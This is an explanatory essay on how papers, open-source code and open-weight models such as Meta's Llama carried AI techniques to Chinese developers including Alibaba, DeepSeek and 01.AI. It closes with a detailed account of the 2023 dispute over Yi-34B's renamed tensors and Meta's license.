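# How open publication and open-weight models carry AI knowledge to China

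## The routes by which AI knowledge reaches Chinese developers

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue any text it receives. American companies built the first widely used ones. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, now build competing models. They have drawn on research papers, open-source code and complete trained models that anyone may download, much of it from American firms such as Meta and Google. By September 2026, however, most of the capable models released for free were Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). How useful a download is depends on which part of a model it contains.

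### What a language model consists of

The architecture specifies which operations the network performs, in what order and at what size. Nearly all current language models use a variant of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from other relevant tokens to each token's list. At the end, the network produces a probability for every possible next token.

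The weights are the numbers that the layers use in these calculations, and they hold everything the model has learned. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of Meta models in enough detail to show how architecture and weights differ. The largest model has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers. A layer of that width holds about 12 × 8,192² weights, or some 805 million, and 80 such layers hold 64.4 billion, close to the model's full count of 65.2 billion. A reader can therefore rebuild the architecture and estimate how many weights it needs, but the paper does not give their values. The distinction between architecture and weights mattered a good deal in the 2023 dispute over Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI.

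Training sets the values of the weights, which start out random, so the network's output is noise at first. The network predicts the next token in real text, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats. The largest LLaMA model went through 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, which makes about 350,000 adjustments. This took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips, or about a million chip-hours.

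The training recipe is the set of choices about data, settings, schedule and engineering that turns an architecture into a good model. For LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues took 67 percent of the text from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and smaller shares from sources such as Wikipedia, books and the code-hosting site GitHub. They removed duplicate lines and non-English pages, then trained a small classifier to recognize pages like those Wikipedia cites as references, and discarded the rest. They also published how large the adjustments to the model were and how quickly they shrank during training. After this stage, called pretraining, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers follow it with fine-tuning, a shorter and cheaper round of training that fits the model to a task such as conversation.

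Even a complete written recipe does not fully convey tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing the work, such as a sense of whether an unstable training run will recover by itself.

### What "open-weight" includes

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The standard in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires the developer to provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

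Developers who release a model's weights usually keep its training data and training code to themselves. For that reason, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish "open-weight" from "open source", a label that companies often attach to open-weight models. They place models on a scale of openness. At the closed end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. Further along, they can use it through an app, send it requests from their own software, or pay the developer to fine-tune it for them. Next come models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Beyond these are models whose developers also release the data and training code, as the research collaboration BigScience did with BLOOM.

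Someone who has a model's weights can run it privately, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards. Neither the developer nor a government can undo the release, because copies remain on other people's machines even if hosting sites take the file down.

### What each route carries

A paper describes an idea and often gives evidence that it works, but the reader has to implement it. Meta worked this way when Touvron and colleagues assembled LLaMA's architecture from published improvements, crediting each one. They took an activation function (a simple operation inside each layer) from Google's PaLM model and a method of marking word order from a 2021 paper by Jianlin Su and colleagues, who worked at a company in Shenzhen. Ideas were therefore moving out of China through papers, as well as into it, before the first Llama appeared.

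Code gives developers a working implementation, so they don't have to build their own. It also includes small decisions that a paper may leave out. But code for running a model is of little use without trained weights, and code for training one still requires data and a great many chips.

Released weights give the recipient a model's capabilities without the recipient paying to train it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training one. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fits on a single chip (parameters are roughly the same as weights), and Meta's engineers report in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that they ran an 816-billion-parameter model on two Apple desktop computers.

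Customers who pay for access to a model receive its outputs, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. But those outputs can be used to train other models. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and companies do it openly with their own systems. Meta, for example, distilled its Muse model into a 30-billion-parameter version called Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) introduced to developers. Distilling a competitor's model is more contentious, and American officials have accused Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale.

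Covert theft, by hacking or through insiders, can transfer unpublished material: the weights of closed models, internal code and records of experiments. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights.

People who move between laboratories also carry tacit knowledge to Chinese developers. Microsoft, for example, opened Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in the late 1990s. In an interview published as *AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider 2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the lab had trained many people who later became founders and technology chiefs of Chinese internet and AI companies.

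### The habit of posting papers on arXiv

Machine learning researchers post preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, on arXiv, an online archive that anyone can read for free. This makes their results public sooner than in most sciences, where results come out after peer review, often in journals that charge readers.

Hadrien Pouget, also of Carnegie, said in the same interview with Welch and Schneider that researchers post preprints to claim a result even if a competitor reaches the conference first. Authors often post their code as well, and other groups build on the work before peer review.

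Sheehan addressed American policymakers who thought that ending joint research would cut Chinese laboratories off from new results. "Those results live on the internet for everyone in the world to access," he said. He argued that machine learning is easy to replicate, so once a paper is online, researchers anywhere can reproduce and extend it if they have basic coding skills, computing power and data. Those conditions can be demanding, since a group that wanted to repeat the largest LLaMA run still needed its million chip-hours.

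The habit also depended on commercial conditions that were already changing when Sheehan spoke in March 2023. Pouget said companies had tolerated open publication because it brought them a reputation and recruits while few of the results could earn money. ChatGPT had just shown that some could. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had told *TIME* that the field would have to start thinking about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read the literature but add nothing to it. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, bet that commercial incentives would outweigh the culture of openness. Pouget thought the outcome was hard to predict, but saw a chance of fewer open releases as private knowledge moved further ahead of public knowledge.

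Open-weight models remain common. They made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (general models that others adapt to their own uses) in 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. That count includes models of every quality, so it doesn't show whether the best models have stayed open.

### Meta's Llama releases

No American company did more than Meta to make model weights a separate route. Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights, case by case, to researchers who applied and accepted a ban on commercial use. A week later someone posted a copy on a file-sharing network. Meta had copies removed from some sites, but the files kept circulating. The general public therefore first got Llama weights through a leak, which does not fit well under either legal diffusion or espionage.

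Llama 2 followed in July 2023, and this time Meta allowed most commercial use. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, kept most of the earlier architecture and trained on 40 percent more text. They released models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a plain and a conversational version, and described the fine-tuning at length. They also trained a 34-billion-parameter model but held it back because they had not had time to test it against misuse. Pretraining the whole family took 3.3 million chip-hours. In a passage on carbon emissions, they pointed out that other companies would not have to repeat this pretraining.

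| Release | Date | Downloadable sizes (billion parameters) | Training text (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 (approved researchers only) | 1–1.4 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | 2 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8, 70 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 1, 3, 11, 90 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70 | more than 15 |
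| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 109 (Scout), 400 (Maverick) | 40 (Scout), 22 (Maverick) |

Llama 4 changed the design to a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its weights for any one token. Willison (2025) noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Scout and Maverick both use 17 billion. Meta also announced a third model, Behemoth, with about 2 trillion parameters, but never released it.

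In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark, a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described a clean break with the Llama family. Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, and on 15 October 2026 it released Muse Spark Open, the 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two desktop machines, under a license that limits commercial use. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model, and in 2023 the company would not have needed to limit that claim to American models.

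### The claim and its rival

Sheehan was talking about research collaboration. Extending his point to espionage gives a stronger claim, that legal diffusion (the spread of knowledge through papers, code and weights that their owners have published) makes covert theft largely redundant. A developer who can read the papers, run the code and download the weights already has most of what a thief could bring back, without the risk. On this view, a shortage of chips, data or experienced engineers still holds such a developer back, rather than a lack of secrets.

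The rival view is that the most valuable knowledge is what leading companies have stopped publishing, including the weights of the strongest models, the methods used to build them and the tacit knowledge of the people who trained them. If so, open releases would let other developers follow at a distance, but those who wanted to catch up quickly would still have reason to distill closed models, recruit staff or steal secrets.

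## How published papers and open code become a trained model

Llama 2, like the first LLaMA, consists largely of parts that other people had published. Touvron and colleagues name a source for each: the 2017 transformer, a rescaling step (RMSNorm), an activation function (SwiGLU), a way of marking word order (RoPE) and a memory-saving form of attention (grouped-query attention). Each part can be written in a line or two of mathematics. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, traced the same parts in a 2024 post about 01.AI's Yi-34B and found that Meta had invented none of them.

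### The transformer and two later improvements

Vaswani and colleagues at Google set out the mathematics of attention, the transformer's central operation, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). From each token's list of numbers, the network computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total marks a relevant token. The softmax function turns the totals into shares that add up to one, and the token receives a mixture of the values in those proportions:

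Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the number of entries in a key. Longer keys produce larger dot products, so without the division by √d, softmax would tend to give almost all the weight to a single token, which makes training harder. Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel, each called a head.

After the attention step, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In the 2017 design it computes max(xW₁, 0)W₂, which means it multiplies the token's list of numbers, x, by a matrix of weights, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Llama 2 still alternates attention and feed-forward steps.

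In a deep stack of layers the numbers can grow or shrink from one layer to the next, which destabilizes training, so the network rescales them as it goes. The older method, layer normalization, subtracts the average of a token's numbers and then divides by their spread. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the subtraction was unnecessary and left it out:

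RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and γ is a list of learned scaling factors. Zhang and Sennrich, who worked at the universities of Edinburgh and Zurich, found that models with RMSNorm performed about as well as before and ran in 7 to 64 percent less time, depending on the model. Llama, Qwen and the models from the French company Mistral all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

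Meta also applied the rescaling before each attention or feed-forward step instead of after it, and credited OpenAI's GPT-3 for this "pre-normalization". EleutherAI lists several groups that proposed it, including Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia. The 2017 researchers had also used this order but reported it inconsistently, so someone working only from their paper could have built the version that is harder to train.

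SwiGLU changes the feed-forward network. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several versions in which one set of numbers acts as a gate on another. With the matrices numbered as in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), the SwiGLU version is:

(Swish(xW₁) ⊙ xW₂) W₃, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swish is a smooth alternative to setting negative numbers to zero. Each number in its output scales the corresponding number in xW₂. This design needs three matrices where the original had two, so Meta made them narrower, with an inner width of 8/3 d instead of 4d, where d is the token width. The three matrices have 8/3 d² weights each, or 8d² in total, the same as the original two with 4d² each. Attention adds 4d², so a LLaMA layer has 12d² weights.

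Shazeer, a Google researcher, could not explain why the gated versions worked better and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Developers use SwiGLU anyway, since they can copy the formula without understanding why it helps.

### Rotary position embeddings came from Shenzhen

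The totals in the attention formula depend on what the tokens are and not on where they stand, so the network needs some other way to track word order. The 2017 transformer added a position signal to each token's numbers. Jianlin Su, of Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen, rotated them instead. RoPE takes the entries of each query and key in pairs, treats a pair (a, b) as a point on a plane and turns it through an angle proportional to the token's position m:

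(a, b) → (a cos mθ − b sin mθ, a sin mθ + b cos mθ)

The product of a query and a key depends on the angle between them. If the query is at position 105 and the key at position 102, they are rotated by 105θ and 102θ, so the angle between them changes by 3θ. It also changes by 3θ at positions 5 and 2. Position therefore affects attention only through the distance between the two tokens. Each pair of numbers turns at a different speed. In a head of 128 numbers with the usual settings, the fastest pair turns one radian per token, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle.

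Su first explained the method, RoPE, in Chinese on his blog. Members of EleutherAI were reading those posts by 18 April 2021. Two days later, Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) published the method in a preprint, *RoFormer*, and EleutherAI published an English explanation, *Rotary Embeddings*, the same day. *Rotary Embeddings* said that RoPE had already attracted wide interest among Chinese language researchers and that EleutherAI wanted to bring it to a wider academic audience.

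They also supplied code and tests. In models of about 1.4 billion parameters, they compared RoPE with learned position signals and with the method in Google's T5 model. They measured loss, the average error in predicting the next token. RoPE's loss was 2.173, compared with 2.240 for learned positions and 2.223 for T5's method. Training also progressed about 30 percent faster with RoPE than with learned positions, though the extra calculation added 1 to 3 percent to running time.

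Touvron and colleagues at Meta adopted RoPE for the first LLaMA and credited EleutherAI's GPT-Neo as their inspiration. The idea had gone from a Chinese blog to an American company through an open-source group, and it returned to China when Alibaba and 01.AI adopted the Llama design. Chinese engineers still work on it. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Huawei and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, rewrites the rotation as matrix operations. The result is mathematically the same but runs faster on neural processing units, the kind of AI chip that Huawei makes.

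### Grouped-query attention and the memory of Yi-34B

A language model writes one token at a time. To avoid repeating work, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, and the chip must read the whole cache for each new token. With long texts, this reading often takes longer than the arithmetic.

In 2019 Shazeer proposed letting all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. This "multi-query" attention shrinks the cache drastically but can make the model worse. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023), also from Google, introduced a compromise that divides the heads into groups and gives each group its own keys and values. A single group gives multi-query attention, and as many groups as heads gives ordinary attention.

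Ainslie and colleagues tested this on a large T5 model that Google had already trained. They averaged the keys and values within each group and then continued training for 5 percent of the original number of steps. With ordinary attention, the model took 1.51 seconds per sample and averaged 47.2 on seven datasets. Multi-query attention cut the time to 0.24 seconds but lowered the score to 46.6. With eight groups, the model took 0.28 seconds, nearly as fast as multi-query attention, and scored 47.1, nearly as high as ordinary attention.

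The preprint appeared in May 2023. In July, Meta released Llama 2 with grouped-query attention in its largest model. Ainslie and colleagues had not tested the method on models like Llama, which lack T5's separate component for reading the input, though they expected it to suit such models even better. Meta's engineers therefore had to run their own comparisons, which they published with the model. 01.AI then went further than Meta by also using grouped-query attention in its 6-billion-parameter model, where its engineers saw no loss of performance.

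Yi-34B shows how much memory the method saves. In *Yi* (2024), the company's technical report, 01.AI lists 60 layers, 56 query heads and 8 key-value heads, with 7,168 numbers per token. Each head therefore handles 7,168 / 56 = 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, and with both a key and a value to store, each token in the cache takes up

2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 245,760 bytes, or 240 KiB.

If all 56 heads kept their own keys and values, the cache would take 1,680 KiB per token, seven times as much. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the length 01.AI first trained the model on, the cache needs 960 MiB instead of 6.6 GiB. 01.AI later extended Yi to 200,000 tokens. At that length the cache takes about 46 GiB, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, whereas separate keys and values would fill four. 01.AI's engineers also halved the cache's size by storing each number in one byte.

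### Choosing among published ideas

EleutherAI concluded from this history that Llama 2 gave 01.AI no innovation that had previously been out of reach. EleutherAI was right about each part individually but left out the work of choosing them. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports that in 2021 Narang and colleagues tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared codebase and found that most brought no improvement. EleutherAI's own members made much the same complaint in their RoPE post that year, writing that very few published improvements carried over between codebases and tasks.

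Technical reports still often describe a new method without showing whether it helped. Türkoğlu used language models to examine 40 reports and counted 73 claims of a new architecture or training method. Only 19 of those claims came with a controlled comparison, in which the model's size, data and amount of training stayed fixed.

LLaMA therefore showed developers in early 2023 that a particular combination of published ideas worked at 65 billion parameters. The combination was not entirely new, because Google had already used SwiGLU, RoPE and multi-query attention together in PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that it described in a 2022 paper. I think calling the combination a discovery would give Meta too much credit.

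 Meta mainly saved later developers some experiments and gave them working code to start from.

Türkoğlu examined Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used open-source library of standard code for running language models. Of 48 architectures that contributors added in 2025, 39 took at least two of their three core blocks (attention, feed-forward network and the layer that joins them) from another model. Across the whole library, Llama was the most common source, with 80 blocks reused in 47 architectures. DeepSeek-V3 was second, with 13 blocks. These counts overstate how alike the models are, because since about 2024 the library's maintainers have preferred to write each new model as an edit of an older one.

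### Alibaba's Qwen and the LLaMA approach

Alibaba's engineers wrote in *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) that they had "adopted the recent open-source approach" of LLaMA, and listed their modifications. Several items on the list, including RoPE, RMSNorm and SwiGLU, were already in LLaMA. Their actual changes included adding constant terms to the calculation of queries, keys and values, which they expected to help with texts longer than those in training. They also computed RoPE's rotation speeds at higher numerical precision.

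The dimensions show how closely they followed Meta.

| | LLaMA 13B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 40 | 40 |
| Numbers per token | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Attention heads | 40 | 40 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Tokens per adjustment | 4 million | 4 million |
| Vocabulary (distinct tokens) | 32,000 | 152,000 |
| Training text (tokens) | 1.0 trillion | 3.0 trillion |
| MMLU score (exam questions in English) | 47.7 | 66.3 |
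| C-Eval score (exam questions in Chinese) | 31.8 | 72.1 |

The two networks have the same shape, and most of Qwen's extra billion weights come from its larger vocabulary. Yet Qwen scored 18.6 points higher on MMLU and 40.3 points higher on C-Eval, gaps too large for the architecture to explain. Alibaba used three times as much text, much of it Chinese, and included examples of instructions and answers in pretraining. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these choices, and neither company released its prepared training text.

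Bai and colleagues also used other open work. They started their vocabulary from one in tiktoken, OpenAI's open-source tokenizer, and added common Chinese characters and words so that the model needs fewer tokens for Chinese text. To handle longer inputs without further training, they adjusted RoPE's rotation speeds with a technique that someone using the name bloc97 had published earlier that year.

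Later versions of Qwen stayed close to this design. Türkoğlu compared the attention code of Qwen3, from 2025, with Llama's and found one active difference, an extra normalization of queries and keys. The change adds two lines and modifies two others, and Alibaba's engineers credited it to a 2023 paper. A short edit can greatly affect training, so the line count doesn't measure how well the models perform.

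### From American mixture-of-experts papers to DeepSeek

A mixture of experts replaces a layer's one large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and sends each token to only a few. Shazeer and colleagues developed the modern form in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). A small gating network G scores the experts E₁ to Eₙ, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion:

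y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

Most experts get a score of zero, and the computer skips them. Shazeer and colleagues used up to thousands of experts but ran only a handful for each example, so the model could have far more weights without a proportional increase in computation. Google's Switch Transformer later simplified the method by using only one expert per token.

*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) made two changes to the mixture-of-experts design. The first was to split each expert into several smaller ones and activate correspondingly more of them. With 16 experts and two active, there are 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four and eight of the 64 are active, the amount of computation stays the same but there are more than 4.4 billion combinations, which lets each expert specialize more narrowly. The second change was to have some shared experts process every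 token, so that the others do not all have to learn the same common knowledge.

Their 16-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Llama 2 7B with roughly 40 percent of the computation, and they released its weights. The Chinese researchers took the idea of a mixture of experts from American papers and developed it further on their own. They could not have copied their design from Meta, whose Llama models did not use a mixture of experts until April 2025.

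DeepSeek has kept this design and kept adding to it from published research. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same fine-grained and shared experts, with a different function for scoring them. DeepSeek also replaced the ordinary feed-forward networks in the first few layers with experts chosen by "hash routing", which Roller and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A fixed formula assigns each token to experts based on its number in the vocabulary, so these layers need no learned gate. By then, Chinese laboratories were also publishing methods that developers elsewhere adopted.

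### What open code does in a training run

To train a model from a published design, engineers need a program that can run for weeks on hundreds or thousands of chips. EleutherAI points out that Meta released code only for loading and running Llama 2, not for training it. Other organizations had published training software, however, and *Yi* names much of what 01.AI used.

Like Meta before it, 01.AI began with web pages from CommonCrawl. Both companies ran the pages through CCNet, an open-source program that identifies each page's language and helps filter out poor text. 01.AI then had to build more filters itself, because the Chinese pages contained a high proportion of pornography and gambling that simple rules did not catch. Both companies split the text into tokens with SentencePiece, an open-source tool from Google.

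PyTorch, which began at Meta, handles the basic calculations of training. A developer writes code for how the network turns an input into a prediction, and PyTorch calculates how a change in each weight would affect the error. Without such a tool, engineers would have to derive and program those calculations by hand. Meta's engineers did write some of them by hand for LLaMA, to save computing time by storing the intermediate results that would take longest to recompute.

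A large model does not fit on one chip during training. Each weight usually needs about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its latest adjustment signal, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. At that rate, 34 billion weights need 544 gigabytes, nearly seven times the memory of an 80-gigabyte A100. 01.AI combined three methods of dividing the load among chips. The first stage of ZeRO, a method in Microsoft's DeepSpeed software, divides the precise copies and running averages among the chips. Nvidia's Megatron-LM provides the other two methods, and can split a single matrix across several chips (tensor parallelism) or place different layers on different chips (pipeline parallelism).

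FlashAttention reduces the memory that attention needs by calculating attention scores in small blocks, without ever storing the full table of scores. For a text of 4,096 tokens, that table has almost 17 million entries per head, and the tables for Yi-34B's 56 heads would take up about 1.9 gigabytes in every layer. Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention in 2022, and within about a year the developers of LLaMA, Qwen and Yi had all used it or part of its code.

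Once a model is trained, Hugging Face Transformers gives other people a standard way to load and fine-tune it. The library finds each block of weights by its tensor name, so 01.AI's choice of names caused trouble when it released Yi-34B. To serve a model to many users, a company can run vLLM, an open-source program built around PagedAttention, a method 01.AI also used. PagedAttention assigns cache memory in small pieces as each answer grows, whereas older systems reserved enough for the longest possible answer. This lets the same hardware produce two to four times as much text at a similar speed for each user, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026).

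A company that downloads PyTorch and Megatron-LM still needs engineers who can build what the open software does not provide. 01.AI's engineers wrote their own system for moving training jobs between cloud providers as chips became available. To handle crashed chips, network faults and sudden jumps in training error, they also built tools to detect faulty machines, take them out of service and restart the job automatically.

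### Forks around American policy events

The technical reports show what a few companies used. Jin and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in records from GitHub, where developers can make their own copy, or fork, of someone else's code. They counted forks in the weeks around the US CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the US chip export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

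Jin and colleagues found that after these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project in the group they associate with China and by 0.012 in the group they associate with the United States. The Chinese increase is equivalent to one additional fork per project every seven weeks. They interpret the difference as a sign that chip restrictions made open, locally run AI more attractive to Chinese developers.

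The study's main weakness is how it identified Chinese developers. Their locations were unknown, so the study classified forks by time of day, counting those made up to and including hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, in which hour 17 ends in the early afternoon in New York. On that clock, the "Chinese" group includes American mornings and the whole working day in Europe and India. It also covers 18 of the 24 hours. If forks were spread evenly over the day and rose by the same percentage everywhere, that group would show three times the American increase. The actual ratio is about twelve, so the length of the window does not fully explain the difference, but this method cannot separate developers in Shanghai from those in Berlin.

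Timing also complicates the comparison, which starts from the week before each event. In October 2022 that week fell in China's National Day holiday, so Chinese developers would have been more active afterwards regardless of US policy. DeepSeek's release of its V3 model on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of that month's export controls, gave people a separate reason to copy language-model code. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other software, which should remove some of the holiday effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction.

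The study therefore supports an association between American policy events and copying at certain hours of the day, but it does not establish that the controls caused the copying. A fork also does not show that anyone ran the code or trained a model with it, and downloading PyTorch in the ordinary way creates no fork. The Qwen and Yi reports are better evidence of what Chinese laboratories took from open software because they name the programs the laboratories ran.

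## The 2023 dispute over 01.AI's Yi-34B and Meta's Llama

01.AI released its Yi models in November 2023 but did not describe how it had built them until March 2024. In the meantime, critics accused the company of disguising Meta's Llama as its own work, citing two labels in Yi-34B's files. Many people in the dispute did not distinguish Llama's architecture from its code or its weights, so they often disagreed about what 01.AI had taken.

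### The launch of Yi-34B

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, began assembling the 01.AI team in March 2023, and the company started work in Beijing in June. By early November, after a funding round that included Alibaba's cloud unit, the company was worth more than $1 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *China start-up 01.AI hits US$1 billion valuation*. Lee called Llama 2 "the gold standard" and presented Yi-34B as a better alternative for developers everywhere.

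01.AI uploaded models of 6 and 34 billion parameters on 2 November 2023 and announced them on 6 November. Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open-weight models, ranked base models (those without fine-tuning for conversation) by their scores on standard tests. TMTPost (2023) reported that Yi-34B took first place with a score of 70.72. It overtook Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, twice its size, and Falcon-180B, five times its size.

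### Eric Hartford's request

Within days Eric Hartford, a researcher at the AI company Convai, opened a discussion on Yi-34B's Hugging Face page. He thanked 01.AI for an excellent model and wrote that it used "exactly Llama's architecture except for two tensors renamed". He asked the company to restore Llama's tensor names because other developers had invested heavily in software for Llama. Otherwise, he predicted, someone would republish Yi with those names.

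01.AI had renamed the scaling factors of RMSNorm, the rescaling step that each Llama layer performs twice, before attention and before the feed-forward network. Llama's code calls each layer's two lists of factors input_layernorm and post_attention_layernorm, and 01.AI had called them ln1 and ln2. Yi-34B has 60 layers and each list holds 7,168 factors, so the renamed lists contain 60 × 2 × 7,168 = 860,160 numbers, about one in 40,000 of the model's weights.

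The network would compute the same output under any names. Software uses them only to put the stored numbers in the right places. A program that loads a model sets up the network, then looks in the file for each block it expects and copies in the numbers. A program written for Llama finds no input_layernorm in Yi's original file, so it either stops with an error or leaves those factors at their starting values, which spoils the model's output. EleutherAI, which had similar problems with its own early releases, gives the example of one developer who writes "layer_one" and another who writes "layer_1". Adapting one program to Yi's names is easy, but the developers of every program that runs or fine-tunes Llama would have to do it.

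Some did, including the developer of ExLlamaV2, a program for running language models, who added a rule that switched to the new names whenever the program detected Yi. Users of Hugging Face's standard library could instead run the code that 01.AI supplied with the model, but they first had to give the library permission to execute downloaded code, which is a security risk. Hartford's prediction also came true when chargoddard published *Yi-34B-Llama*, a copy with Llama's names. Standard code could load the copy's network without that permission, although the tokenizer still needed it.

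### 01.AI's apology and its other explanations

Richard Lin, who signed as the Yi team's open source director, replied on 14 November and agreed to restore the names. He said engineers had renamed parts of the code during "extensive training experiments" and had forgotten to change the names back before the release. He apologized for the confusion and asked whether Hartford wanted to submit the correction himself. Another participant told Lin not to worry about something so minor.

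The company gave the press other explanations. TechNode reported that on the same day 01.AI told Chinese outlets that Yi drew on the industry's best public results and that its design was based on the proven structure of GPT. The claim about GPT was true only in the broad sense that both models are transformers. Yi shares RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary position embeddings with Llama, and GPT-3 has none of them. A day later, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* reported the company's statement that it had changed the names to "fully test" the Llama model and had not meant to mask its source.

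Many Chinese commentators suspected that 01.AI had renamed parts of Llama to disguise where the design came from. The renaming would have disguised it very poorly. A Llama layer has nine named blocks of weights: four matrices for attention, three for the feed-forward network and two lists of scaling factors. 01.AI kept seven of those names, which anyone who knew Llama could recognize. But it also changed the label that tells software which architecture to load, from LlamaForCausalLM to YiForCausalLM, and called its code file modeling_yi.py. A user who saw only those names would have taken the design for 01.AI's own.

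Lin's explanation is plausible. 01.AI's engineers wrote in *Yi*, their technical report, that they had run extensive preliminary experiments on the architecture, and people rename parts of a program in that sort of work. But they wrote this after the dispute, so it only weakly confirms Lin's explanation.

01.AI restored Llama's names and the LlamaForCausalLM label. JosephusCheung, in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, took the label as an admission that Yi derived from Llama. The Yi team answered that it had "explicitly used the Llama architecture" but that Yi was not a derivative. In late November, 01.AI still publicly described the models only as trained from scratch, without crediting Llama. It later added thanks to the Llama community for reducing the effort of building a model, and said that Yi had the same architecture as Llama but used none of its weights.

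### Whether Meta's license applied to Yi

JosephusCheung had argued in the original discussion that Hartford's request would cause 01.AI legal trouble. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets most companies use Llama 2 for free, but forbids them to use the "Llama Materials", or anything the model produces, to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model have to request a separate license, which Meta may refuse.

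Meta's definition of the Llama Materials includes code for running the model as well as trained weights. JosephusCheung reasoned that if Yi were released in Llama's format, it would run on Llama's code, so 01.AI would be using Meta's materials for a competing model. 01.AI could avoid Meta's ban on such use only by declaring Yi a derivative of Llama 2. But then it would have to pass on Meta's terms, including the one about 700 million users, and could no longer claim sole ownership of the Yi models, as it had in its own license.

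Others in the thread objected that Meta's license covered the trained weights, not the architecture, which Meta had openly published. One compared the case to the format in which programs send requests to OpenAI's models. Many companies copy that format for their own services without being bound by OpenAI's terms. The comparison works for the architecture, but these participants were wrong that the license covered only weights, since Meta's definition expressly mentions code.

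Hugging Face gave a better answer when it said that its Transformers library runs Llama with code that is not under Meta's license. The company said it had made sure of this when it added the model. The copyright notice in *Upload modeling_flash_llama.py*, a modified version of that code, lists EleutherAI and Hugging Face as the owners. According to the notice, the code comes from EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX library, with changes to match Meta's architecture, and anyone may use it under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Meta's definition of Llama Materials also covers only what Meta distributes through its download page. Someone who ran Yi with Hugging Face's code was therefore not using Llama Materials.

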